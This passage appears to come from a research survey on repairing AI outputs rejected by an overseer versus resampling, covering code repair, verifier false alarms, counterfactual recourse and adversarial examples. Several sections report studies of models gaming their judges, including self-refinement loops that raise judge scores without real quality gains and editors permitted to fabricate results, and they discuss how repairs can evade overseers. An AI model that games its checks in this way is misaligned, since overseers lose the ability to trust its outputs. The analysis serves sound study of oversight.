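Models that reason at length before they answer also lose variety when they see their earlier attempts. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two ways of producing several solutions. In parallel sampling, the model writes each solution independently, and a majority vote or a set of tests picks one. In sequential sampling, the model sees one or all of its previous solutions before it answers again. Parallel sampling did better on 30 mathematics competition problems and 167 programming problems, with models including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

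Gu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that parallel sampling benefits from using a vote or tests to select a solution, but the gap remained when they selected among the sequential solutions in the same way. The second was the length of the prompt. They put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 62.2% to 63.2%.

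The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration, for which the researchers found more support. Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions to the same programming problem had an average similarity of 0.877 out of 1 when sampled in parallel, and 0.963 when the model saw its last solution. The models also reasoned less when they could see earlier solutions. In one case, Qwen3-14B answered 147 twice in a row with almost the same working, although the correct answer was 735. The researchers also found attention patterns in Qwen3-14B that copy from earlier solutions, whether or not those solutions are correct.

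Sequential sampling differs somewhat from repairing a rejected output. In the mathematics test, the model had to answer again even when its previous solution was right, so it could turn a correct answer that an accurate overseer would have released into a wrong one. On the programming problems, one version of the method used test errors, but only from the few tests the model was allowed to see, and a program could pass those tests and still be wrong.

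When Gu and colleagues also gave the models errors from the hidden tests, sequential sampling matched parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models may therefore gain more from test output than the small ones in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* did. The feedback was unusually good because it came from the same tests that decided whether a program was correct, and few overseers of ordinary text can supply anything comparable.

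### When the first attempt is better

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found that, for larger models, repair could match or beat resampling. Each model had five attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval. Under repair, it made one attempt and then up to four corrections, each time with its last program and the error message in the prompt. Under resampling, it wrote five independent programs.

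| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with resampling | Tokens with repair | Tokens with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Resampling did better with the weakest model, as *Try Again, Don't Look Back* would suggest. The differences are small, between four and six problems. Arimbur acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because the repairing model always chose its most probable next word, while the resampling model chose partly at random. The experiment therefore can't show how much of any difference came from the error messages.

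The comparison also overstates the saving in tokens, because repair stopped at the first success while resampling produced all five programs for every problem. Qwen3 32B wrote 225 programs under repair and 820 under resampling, so repair used more tokens per attempt. An operator who resamples only after a rejection would avoid most of the extra tokens.

The type of error predicted whether a repair would work. Models eventually repaired about 77% of the programs that had used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran but gave the wrong result. An error message about an undefined name identifies the name, whereas a failed test may show only that something is wrong. An overseer's findings can also vary in how specific they are. "The frequency contradicts the patient's record" would help an editor of the methotrexate letter much more than "unsafe".

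The gain from repair also depended on the instructions. Arimbur normally gave the model the error and asked for a corrected function. When Arimbur also asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the cause of the error, the gain from two rounds of repair rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points. Some of this increase may be noise, because the model's first-attempt success rate varied by three points between runs that should have been identical.

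### Guidance without the old attempt

A system can give a model information from a failure without showing it the failed attempt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs to control the arm, and every method started from the same 252 initial failures. The model had up to five retries, each starting from the original scene.

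In the main method, a set of rules gave each failure one of 14 labels, which determined the fixed instructions given to the model. If the robot had lifted a cube and then dropped it, for example, the instructions said to keep the gripper closed after lifting. The model then wrote a whole new program without seeing the old one. Aphale and Singh compared this method with resampling, with editing the old program, and with two kinds of guidance that didn't depend on the current failure.

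| Method | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| New program, guidance for the current type of failure | 85.3% |
| New program, guidance for a different type of failure | 86.1% |
| New program, same guidance for every failure on a task | 86.1% |
| Resampling, no guidance | 68.3% |
| Edit of the old program, guidance for the current type of failure | 21.4% |

Editing did far worse here than in any of the experiments above. In the editing condition, the model saw its old program and was also told to revise it instead of writing a new one. Aphale and Singh warn that they can't say which of these changes caused the low recovery rate, though an operator who wants a small edit would normally make both. The generator was also very poor at this task, with 18.9% of its programs succeeding at first, so it often had little worth keeping.

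The guidance helped just as much when it was meant for a different type of failure. It seems to have worked by giving the model useful facts about the task, which could have been provided from the start. On 700 new scenes, including the guidance in the prompt for the first attempt raised initial success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although this prompt also had different general instructions. After up to six attempts, the model had succeeded in 92.4% of scenes, compared with 89.6% when it got guidance only after a failure and 73.1% with resampling alone. In the same way, a clinic whose overseer keeps finding letters that wrongly list methotrexate as a daily dose might do better to give the generator the correct schedule in advance than to repair each letter.

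Guidance can also be wrong for the task. In a test where the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, the standard instructions were to grasp the object at its centre. Recovery fell to 82.5%, compared with 97.5% for resampling. With a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, guidance made no difference to stacking, where both methods recovered the same 52 of 55 failures.

### When most of the rejected answers are right

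In all the repair experiments above, the rejected programs were wrong. Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a case with many false alarms. A DeepSeek model answered 1,319 school mathematics problems and got 58 of them wrong. Simple checks, such as checking the arithmetic, flagged 508 answers as suspicious, but only 43 of those were wrong. The other 465 were correct, so a careless repair could easily do more harm than good.

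Xia's system, GuardedRepair, sends each flagged answer, its original working and a hint about the suspected fault to a larger DeepSeek model. The larger model writes up to three new solutions. The system accepts the first one that passes stricter checks, including whether the working supports the final answer. If none passes, it keeps the original answer.

| Method | Calls to the larger model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
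|---|---|---|---|
| Solve every problem again | 1,319 | 13 | 47 |
| Solve the flagged problems again | 508 | 13 | 7 |
| Up to three new solutions to each flagged problem, same checks | 1,498 | 12 | 3 |
| GuardedRepair | 1,498 | 17 | 0 |

The last two methods used the same number of calls and the same checks, and differed only in whether the larger model saw the original working and the hint, so the comparison favours showing them. However, Xia ran GuardedRepair three more times with the same original answers, and it fixed 19, 13 and 12 errors and broke 0, 1 and 2 right answers. The weakest of these runs had almost the same result as the single run of the method without the original working.

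This experiment tests careful replacement more than minimal editing. Every candidate is a complete new solution, and one of the three prompts tells the model to solve the problem from the beginning and treat the old working only as a warning. GuardedRepair keeps the whole original answer when the case for replacing it is weak. The 47 broken answers in the table suggest that this default was very valuable here.

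Keeping a flagged answer when the system finds no convincing replacement also leaves some errors uncorrected. The checks had flagged some of the 41 wrong answers that remained after GuardedRepair finished. This policy makes sense if most flags are false alarms and a mistake does little damage, but a clinic could hardly send out a letter flagged for an overdose on that basis.

GuardedRepair could improve results more when a much weaker model wrote the original solutions. On four samples of 1,000 problems from another collection, it fixed between 87 and 104 errors and broke between zero and six correct answers.

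### Keeping the part before the fault

A system can also keep an output up to its first error and regenerate everything after that point, as *REPOT* does with failed plans. In the methotrexate letter, that would remove the daily alarm along with the wrong dose.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tried this on mathematics, science and common-sense questions with eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models wrote their reasoning as separate steps. When a solution was wrong, the model picked out the first faulty step, and a program deleted that step and everything after it. The model then continued from the remaining steps. With an outside check against the right answers, the method produced gains of 15–31%.

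Its success depended heavily on the model finding the right place to cut. The models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the correct answer when the steps they kept were all sound as when those steps included an error. Depending on the model, 36–90% of the cuts left only sound steps, and larger models generally did better. These figures are approximate because Samanta and colleagues relied on agreement among three Claude models to locate the first error.

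The method was much weaker when the models had to judge their own answers. They corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, the procedure improves accuracy only if more than about 27% of the first answers are wrong. The longer it ran, the worse the models became at recognising the correct answers still in the loop. For models of 14 billion parameters or more, a version that passed the model's criticisms to the next attempt did at least as well as two methods that rewrite the whole response. The main comparisons don't include plain resampling, so it is unclear whether keeping a sound beginning is better than starting again.

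Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, directly tested the smallest possible edit. They had a diffusion language model, the type that LLaDA-Guard is built on, solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, where every cell has exactly one correct digit. For 77 failed puzzles, they blanked out the incorrect cells and no others, then had the model fill them in again, which solved only six of the puzzles.

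The model's reasoning was in the same text as its answer and still supported the wrong digits. Blanking out some of the reasoning as well raised the number of repaired puzzles to 13. Knowing exactly where the fault was therefore wasn't enough to fix it. A one-word repair of a letter could fail the same way if the model that fills the gap relies on the surrounding sentences. For example, if the next sentence recommends a daily alarm, "day" fits best.

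For other tasks, Oh and colleagues trained a verifier to predict from an unfinished answer whether the final result would be correct. When the verifier's score is low, their method regenerates the latest block of 32 tokens and keeps the original unless a new version scores higher. They also used the verifier to choose the best of four complete answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and programming benchmarks.

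| Model | One answer | Regenerating blocks | Best of four complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base, after further training | 35.3% | 43.4% | 44.9% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 39.4% | 44.8% | 49.8% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 45.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% |

Generating complete answers gave the best results on average but used about four times as much compute as generating a single answer. Regenerating blocks used between 1.6 and 3.5 times as much. Many of the successful repairs kept very little of the original answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the model replaced the first block and wrote everything after it anew in 114 of the 154 corrected answers.

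### Moving to the nearest safe action

In machine control, researchers can compare small changes with large ones under an overseer that never accepts an unsafe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison using programs that learn by trial and error to balance a pendulum or keep a simulated drone steady. The overseer is a safety check that uses a mathematical model of the machine to verify, before each action, that the action can't lead to an unsafe state. The check can reject safe actions.

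If the program proposes an action that fails the check, *action projection* changes it to the closest verified action, which is a direct case of minimal-edit repair. *Action replacement* instead picks a verified action at random. Like resampling, it keeps nothing of the original, but the new action doesn't come from the program.

Krasowski and colleagues ran the drone task with five learning algorithms and ten random starting points for each. On average, programs trained with replacement earned higher rewards than those trained with projection, and the safety check intervened less often. Penalizing the programs for every intervention improved the results of both methods, and both then outperformed training without a safety check.

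Part of the reason may be that projection moves every rejected action to the boundary of the verified set, so while the program is learning it tries actions at the boundary too often and those further inside too rarely. Random replacement spreads the attempts over the whole set. A language model that has finished training wouldn't benefit from this kind of exploration, so the result is stronger evidence about training than about repairing individual outputs.

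Both repair and resampling kept the drone safe throughout, as the theory predicts. Staying close to the original action did not make the system safer when the overseer missed no bad outputs, so any difference in safety between the two methods must come from bad outputs that a less reliable overseer accepts.

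## Whether passing the check means the fault is gone

The main objection to repair is that searching for the smallest passing edit tends to produce edits that pass the check without fixing the fault. Finding the nearest accepted output is the same optimisation problem as finding an *adversarial example*, a slightly altered input that a classifier gets wrong.

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, give a formula that covers both searches:

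$$\min_{x'} \; d_1(x, x') + \lambda \, d_2\big(f(x'), t\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered input, $f$ the classifier and $t$ the desired verdict. The first term measures how far $x'$ is from $x$, the second measures how far the classifier's verdict is from $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If any verdict other than $t$ carries an infinite penalty, the formula becomes the one Ustun and colleagues use for recourse, and it applies to repair in the same way.

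*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the source of the refused-loan example, described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees because an adversarial example has to fool the classifier, whereas recourse may or may not. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits is always right. You can still look for the smallest change to a picture of a 3 that would make the classifier label it a 9, and the result is a picture of a 9 that looks much like the 3. But this classifier has no adversarial examples, because nothing fools it.

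In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant could win approval by earning €5,000 more and having one fewer outstanding loan, or by claiming on the form to have two more pets than she has. Both changes solve the same problem, but only the second is an attack. Whether a search for the nearest accepted output produces genuine repairs or gaming therefore depends on where the overseer is wrong.

Overseers tend to be wrong about the inputs such a search finds. Freiesleben explains why this happens with images. There are vastly more possible images than a classifier has seen in training, and the training images of different classes differ greatly from one another. The nearest image with a different verdict is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's verdict on it is unreliable. The problem is milder for loan records, which have fewer features with simpler relations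 between them. Text is more like images in the number of possible inputs. But a language model that edits a letter mostly writes ordinary sentences, so it should produce unfamiliar inputs less often than a program that tries arbitrary characters.

### How alike the two searches are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when recourse methods and attacks give the same answer. In the simplest case, the classifier computes a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where $w$ contains the feature weights, and accepts if the score is at least zero. With suitable settings, a standard recourse method with target score $s$ makes the change on the left, and DeepFool, a well-known attack, makes the change on the right.

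$$\delta_{\text{recourse}} = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{attack}} = \frac{-f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the recourse method aims exactly for the boundary, then $s = 0$ and the two changes are identical. Both go straight to the boundary and change each feature in proportion to its weight, whether that feature is debt or the number of pets.

The similarity also holds for neural networks, which aren't linear. Using data about income and bail decisions, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between recourse methods and attacks of the same type was 0.90 to 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers ask whether decision makers who give recourse advice are tricking their own models. The correlations don't settle this, because they measure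 how similar the changes are to each other, not whether the changes affect the true outcome.

Leemann and colleagues call a small change *non-adversarial recourse* if it changes the classifier's verdict and the new verdict is correct. In their example, a panel of human experts makes the final decision on a loan after seeing the model's score, so advice that improves only the score does not help the applicant.

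The experiments tested three recourse methods and three attacks on four datasets, covering law school grades, two kinds of credit and reoffending. Nobody knows the true outcome for an altered record, so the experiments simulated experts with a simple classifier that looks up the five most similar past cases and considers only some of the features. If the simulated experts rejected a change, it was made 10% larger and tried again, up to five times.

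The attacks weren't consistently worse than the recourse methods at convincing the experts. One attack and one recourse method usually convinced them most often, and the other two attacks often did better than the standard recourse method. The attacks also tended to make larger changes. Leemann and colleagues suspect that recourse methods focus too much on keeping changes small. That would count against minimal-edit repair, because its purpose is to keep changes small.

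Changing how the methods measured edit cost made little difference, and the quality of the model mattered more. Flipping a quarter of the labels in the training data lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.5–5%, but finding a change that convinced the experts then took more attempts. Training the model on inputs altered to fool it helped substantially on the law school data and less on the other datasets. These results come from simulated experts and tabular data, but they suggest that an operator should improve the overseer before refining the measure of edit cost.

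### A credit card that changes nothing

A change can satisfy a classifier without improving anything because classifiers use whatever predicts the outcome, including things the outcome causes. Suppose savings help people repay loans, and banks offer more credit cards to people who have repaid. The number of cards then predicts repayment without causing it. A bank's score adds two points for every £1,000 saved and three for every card, and the bank approves loans at 20 points. The invented figures below are for an applicant with 17 points.

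| Change | Effort | Score | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17 | 60% |
| Opens a card and never uses it | An hour | 20 | 60% |
| Saves another £1,500 | Six months | 20 | 75% |

Ordinary recourse recommends the card, because it is the easiest way to reach 20 points. König and colleagues replace the condition that the model accepts with a condition on the real outcome:

$$\min_{a} \; \mathrm{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(Y = 1 \mid do(a), x\big) \ge \bar{\gamma}$$

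$Y = 1$ means that the applicant repays, and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the minimum probability of repayment that the advice has to reach. $do(a)$ means that the applicant actually takes action $a$, which matters because people who already have an extra card may well repay more often, but opening one doesn't make anybody more likely to repay. If $\bar{\gamma}$ is 70%, only the savings qualify.

König and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every action. In one case, an employer's model predicted programming skill from causes of skill, such as a degree, and signs of it, such as the number of GitHub contributions. Methods that aimed only at acceptance always recommended improving the GitHub profile, and almost nobody who followed the advice became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more experience, which takes far more effort.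 In another dataset, every feature the model used was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. There, an acceptance-focused method that took causes into account produced improvement, though only about half the time, because it aimed for a predicted chance of 50%.

Avasarala and colleagues track an action's effect on the features separately from its effect on the true outcome. The dummy card changes the features but not the true outcome. The researchers then train the bank's model on applicants as they would be after following the model's advice. On two credit datasets, one of them partly synthetic, a model trained in the usual way did increasingly worse than theirs as applicants responded more strongly. They measured prediction error, which is only indirect evidence about how many applicants would game the model.

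### From credit scores to text

A word that triggers a filter often plays the same role as the credit card. People who write abusive messages use the word "idiot" more than others do, so a filter that looks for it will often be right. Deleting the last word of "Nobody here wants you, idiot" gets the message past the filter, but the message is still cruel. A real repair would have to remove the rejection of the reader, which would leave little of the message. The "damn you!" fix in the Guardrails AI documentation and the change from "once a day" to "every morning" in the methotrexate letter have the same weakness. König and colleagues mention a similar case in recruitment, where adding certain keywords to a CV may raise an applicant's score without making them better at the job.

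The comparison with credit scores isn't exact, because the wording of a letter can itself be a cause. Patients act on what they read, so changing the right word changes the dose they take. An edit therefore matters for its effect on what the reader will do. Applying König and colleagues' condition would require an estimate of how likely the patient is to take the correct dose after reading the edited letter, and few operators have one. Even for ordinary recourse, the method needs a map of which features cause which, and König and colleagues acknowledge that such maps are rarely available.

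### Scores that rise without the quality

Experiments with language models show how often this happens, although most don't limit how much the model rewrites. An early example, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), started with 23 college application essays written by people. A language model scored each essay against a written rubric and gave feedback, and then the same model, in a separate role, revised the essay. This cycle ran five times. Three human annotators used the same rubric to grade each version without seeing the others.

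With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores for grammar and punctuation kept improving, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or declined. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge made the same mistakes about quality, so the revisions moved towards what they call a "shared adversarial example". The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Both models are old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

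In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, to review and edit 984 papers submitted to conferences on language technology. Each paper went through ten rounds of review and editing. One set of instructions allowed only cosmetic edits, and another allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including made-up results. For comparison, the same model repeatedly scored the unedited papers.

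| Instructions to the editor | Scored higher after ten rounds | Scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
| No explicit limits | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including fabrication | 36% | 28% |

After cosmetic edits, 36% of papers scored higher, but 27% scored higher without any edits because the reviewer's scores vary. Cosmetic editing therefore had a real but small effect. Letting the editor fabricate didn't help more, perhaps because it rarely did so or because the additions made the papers inconsistent. Hatzel and colleagues didn't have people review the edited papers, so some of the gain may reflect clearer writing, which a human reviewer might also have rewarded.

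### When the objections are wrong

In both of those experiments, the risk was that an output would win approval it didn't deserve. The opposite risk is a false alarm that leads to a damaging repair. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured such damage with a program instead of another language model. The study used 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. A language model judged each response, the model that had written it revised it based on the judge's report, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met.

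In one condition, the judge saw the response but not the instruction, and revisions based on its reports fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. When the model was told to revise without a report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The bad reports only slightly reduced the number of requirements the model fixed, but they made it break about six times as many.

Kumar and colleagues traced the 331 broken requirements to two causes. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of them as violated, and the other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. A strict limit on the size of edits might have prevented many of the side effects, but it wouldn't have helped much with the 185, because even a small edit can break a requirement if the editor has been told to change the wrong thing.

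They repeated the test on factual questions and school arithmetic. The table shows the share of requirements met or correct answers given after one round of revision.

| Feedback | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
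| No judge, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The checking program's own findings | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For factual questions, the "relevant material" was the source text, and the judge without it still saw the question. A deployed overseer could realistically be in that position. It could also realistically see the user's request but not the requirements set elsewhere, for example by the company that runs the service. In a smaller test of this second setup, revision lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

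The instruction to revise did the most harm in arithmetic, where it broke 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to see what it missed, but has nothing further to consult after finishing a calculation. The judge in the table, a Google Gemini model, made arithmetic slightly worse even when it saw the material, while Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same material improved all three tasks by 6 to 16 points.

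These results matter more where overseers often object to correct text, as they do in medicine. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. The system split each answer into individual claims, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. The system rewrote only the claims that this verifier refuted, so it is close to repair in the strict sense.

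The researchers then examined all 606 claims that the verifier had refuted on its first pass and found that only 284 were false, which a physician confirmed. In 235 cases the verifier was wrong, and in the other 87 the claim deviated from another source or reflected a different version of a guideline. More than half of the claims sent for rewriting therefore contained no hallucination. The system usually produced a version that passed the verifier, but the rewriting had introduced 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers. The final answers also contained 76 claims that the verifier still refuted, and 27 of those were correct.

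Masimov and colleagues found that the system reduced hallucinated content about tenfold. That figure may be too favourable, because a single run caught only 36–41% of the known hallucinations. When a physician checked 100 accepted claims without knowing the verdicts, the estimated error rate was 3.2% (plausible range 0.7–6.7%). So in this system, passing the check was fairly good evidence that a claim was right, but failing it was weak evidence that the claim was wrong.

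A rewriter can also satisfy a verifier by making an answer less specific. "Take methotrexate regularly" doesn't contradict any guideline, but it doesn't tell the patient how often to take it. Masimov and colleagues told the model that wrote the first answers not to hedge, because vague wording can let errors pass verification. It would make sense to give the rewriter the same instruction.

### A second overseer

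The most direct reply to the objection is to have a second overseer check the repaired output. The repairer should never see this overseer's verdicts or reasons, so it can't adapt to them.

We can use the formula for $q$, the share of released repairs that are bad, to estimate how much a second overseer could help. In the earlier example, the overseer missed half of the failed repairs and $q$ was 11.6%. Suppose a second overseer rejects 5% of genuine repairs and misses 20% of failed ones, independently of the first. Then $q$ falls to 2.7%. If the two overseers tend to miss the same failures, so that the second accepts 70% of the failed repairs the first missed, $q$ falls only to 8.8%.

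The evidence is mixed on how independent a second overseer would be. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the human ones, so even the same model can help if it judges without that context. König and colleagues found that other models trained on the same data to similar accuracy seldom accepted changes aimed only at gaining the first model's acceptance, but nearly always accepted real improvements. Both results suggest that gaming is often specific to one overseer.

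Other results are less encouraging. In the cardiology study, a second verifier agreed with the first on only 74% of claims, so an operator would often have to decide which was right. Kumar and colleagues acted only on faults that two versions of the same judge both reported. After three rounds, the responses met 89.3% of the requirements, compared with 89.9% for a model simply told to revise.

A second overseer also loses much of its value if its rejections start another round of repair, because the system would then keep going until it found an output that fooled both. If the second overseer rejects a repair, the system should refuse or pass the output to a person. If a generator deliberately works against its check, miss rates measured on ordinary outputs may be far too low, and even two overseers provide less protection than those rates suggest.

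### Checks on outcomes and stronger overseers

Another reply is to check something closer to the harm than the wording. A program could read the dose and the days from the repaired letter and compare them with the prescription. This would catch both "every morning" and 2 mg taken daily, provided the program read the letter correctly. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, feedback from the checking program improved results on all three tasks, and on factual questions and arithmetic it turned no correct answers into wrong ones. But a program checks only what someone thought to include, which is why Stroebl and colleagues found incorrect code that had passed a limited set of tests. The real outcome often comes too late to help, as when a bank learns whether an applicant repays only after it has made the loan.

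With a more accurate overseer, fewer small edits can make an output pass without fixing its fault. In Leemann and colleagues' experiments, improving accuracy helped more than improving the measure of cost. One way to prevent such edits from passing is to make the overseer ignore signals that are easy to manipulate, but König and colleagues point out that this can reduce accuracy, because those signals may be very informative. For example, a hospital that ignored visitors' coughs would be harder to fool with cough drops, but it would also miss more infections.

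Operators can instead look for the kind of fault the overseer detects least reliably. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, do this for a system that makes one small repair to each draft. They damage a response in one respect, for instance by leaving out required content or adding an unsupported claim, and check whether a verifier prefers the original. They test candidate verifiers on several kinds of damage and choose the one with the best score on its worst kind. A verifier that is right 80% of the time on each of three kinds would beat one that scores 95%, 95% and 55%, even though the second has the higher average.

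The chosen verifier finds one weakness in the draft, guides the repair, and then scores the result. The system releases the repaired version only if it scores higher than the draft by a set margin, and otherwise releases the draft. Because the same verifier guides the repair and judges it, a repair could pass without removing the fault, as the objection says. Even so, in a separate evaluation whose results the system never received, its answers beat unrepaired ones 59% of the time with a small model and 57% with a larger one. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, the average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. These gains are modest, but they show that a loop with a single overseer doesn't have to end in gaming.

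A clinic could test its overseer in a similar way, using pairs of letters that differ only in how they express the dose. If the clinic includes edits that avoid the rule without changing the dose, it can directly estimate the miss rate for failed repairs and compare it with the rate for ordinary bad drafts.

### Fewer attempts

Limiting the number of repairs is easy, and the experiments suggest that it loses little. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, Kumar and colleagues found that using a judge with access to the instruction added 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. With a judge that saw only the response, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. Stopping after one round would have kept most of the benefit from the first judge but also allowed most of the damage from the second.

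The number of objections the system acts on in each round also matters. When the model responded only to the bad judge's most serious complaint, the loss in one round shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8. Smaller repairs did less harm here, but ignoring the judge would still have been better.

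## Which change counts as smallest, and whether it can be made

Minimal-edit repair needs a measure of edit size, and which edit is smallest can depend on the measure, as it can in recourse. Suppose a bank would approve a loan applicant after any one of three sets of changes. The table gives each change as a share of that feature's full range in the data, so 0.50 for debt means a change equal to half the difference between the highest and lowest debts.

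| Option | Debt | Income | Savings | Credit cards | Features changed | Total change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Option A changes the fewest features, B has the smallest total change, and C avoids any large change. If $\delta_j$ is the change to feature $j$, the last three columns are the norms

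$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 = \#\{j : \delta_j \neq 0\}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

Recent recourse methods still measure the size of a change differently. *From Search to Sampling* (Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi, 2025) presents GenRe, which scales each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the changes. *PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) sorts numerical features into bands and counts how many features change band. Doubling an income therefore counts as a larger change than raising it slightly under GenRe, but the two count the same under PAR if each moves the applicant into a new band.

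The effort a change takes also differs between people. Paying off £1,000 might take one applicant a month and another, with three children to support, a year. If a cost function assigns both the same figure, one of them will get poor advice. A researcher or the bank usually chooses the figures, and neither has to make the change. GenRe can produce several options for the same applicant, who can then pick the easiest.

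A clinician who reviews the edits to a repaired letter may care most about how many places changed, while the patient needs the advice to be right. The operator has to decide which of these the measure of edit size should reflect.

### Measuring an edit to text

Suppose a correct letter to a patient contains the sentence "You should take methotrexate on the same day each week." Inserting "not" after "should" adds one word and reverses the advice. The paraphrase "Choose one day for your methotrexate and keep to it every week" takes ten word edits but doesn't change the advice. The table adds two other edits that a word count doesn't distinguish.

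| Edit | Words changed | Change in meaning | Likely effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | 1 | Reversed | May take doses at irregular intervals |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 10 | Almost none | None |
| Change "Monday" to "Tuesday" before treatment starts | 1 | A different day | Almost none |
| Change one digit of the clinic's phone number | 1 | A different number | Can't reach the clinic |

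Counting characters has the same weakness. Inserting "not" in a letter of 1,000 characters would lower the length part of RARR's preservation score by only 0.004, so the score depends on human raters to notice the reversed meaning.

An operator could instead have a language model judge whether each version of a sentence follows from the other. This check should catch the "not" and accept the paraphrase, but models also make mistakes in these judgements, as Kohli's experiment showed.

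Measuring the change in consequences seems closest to what matters, but it can't simply replace the word count in the formula for repair. Repairing an overdose is supposed to change what the patient does. If the formula minimises that change, the smallest repair that passes the clinic's original rule is to replace "once a day" with "every morning". The patient would still do exactly the same thing, so the measure would favour gaming the rule. A better measure would count only the changes that aren't needed to remove the fault, but the operator would have to know what the fault is.

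### Programs with a known smallest fix

Researchers can avoid this problem in computer programs by planting the fault themselves. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took correct solutions to 400 Python problems, planted one or two bugs in each, and asked models to fix them. Half the programs needed a change to only one token, which here means a word, number or symbol of code. None needed changes to more than two lines.

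If $C$ is the program with the bug, $G$ the original correct program and $M$ the model's version, the excess edit is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C),$$

where $d$ is the number of token edits between two programs, divided by the length of the longer one. An excess of zero means that the model changed no more than it had to, and an excess of 0.3 means that it changed roughly another 30% of the program.

One program needed only a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the input, converted data types and handled missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

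The table shows results for eight of the models, all set to reason before answering. The last two columns show results after Zhu and colleagues added one clause to the request, asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible".

| Model | Fixed | Excess edit | Fixed, with added clause | Excess edit, with added clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
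| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
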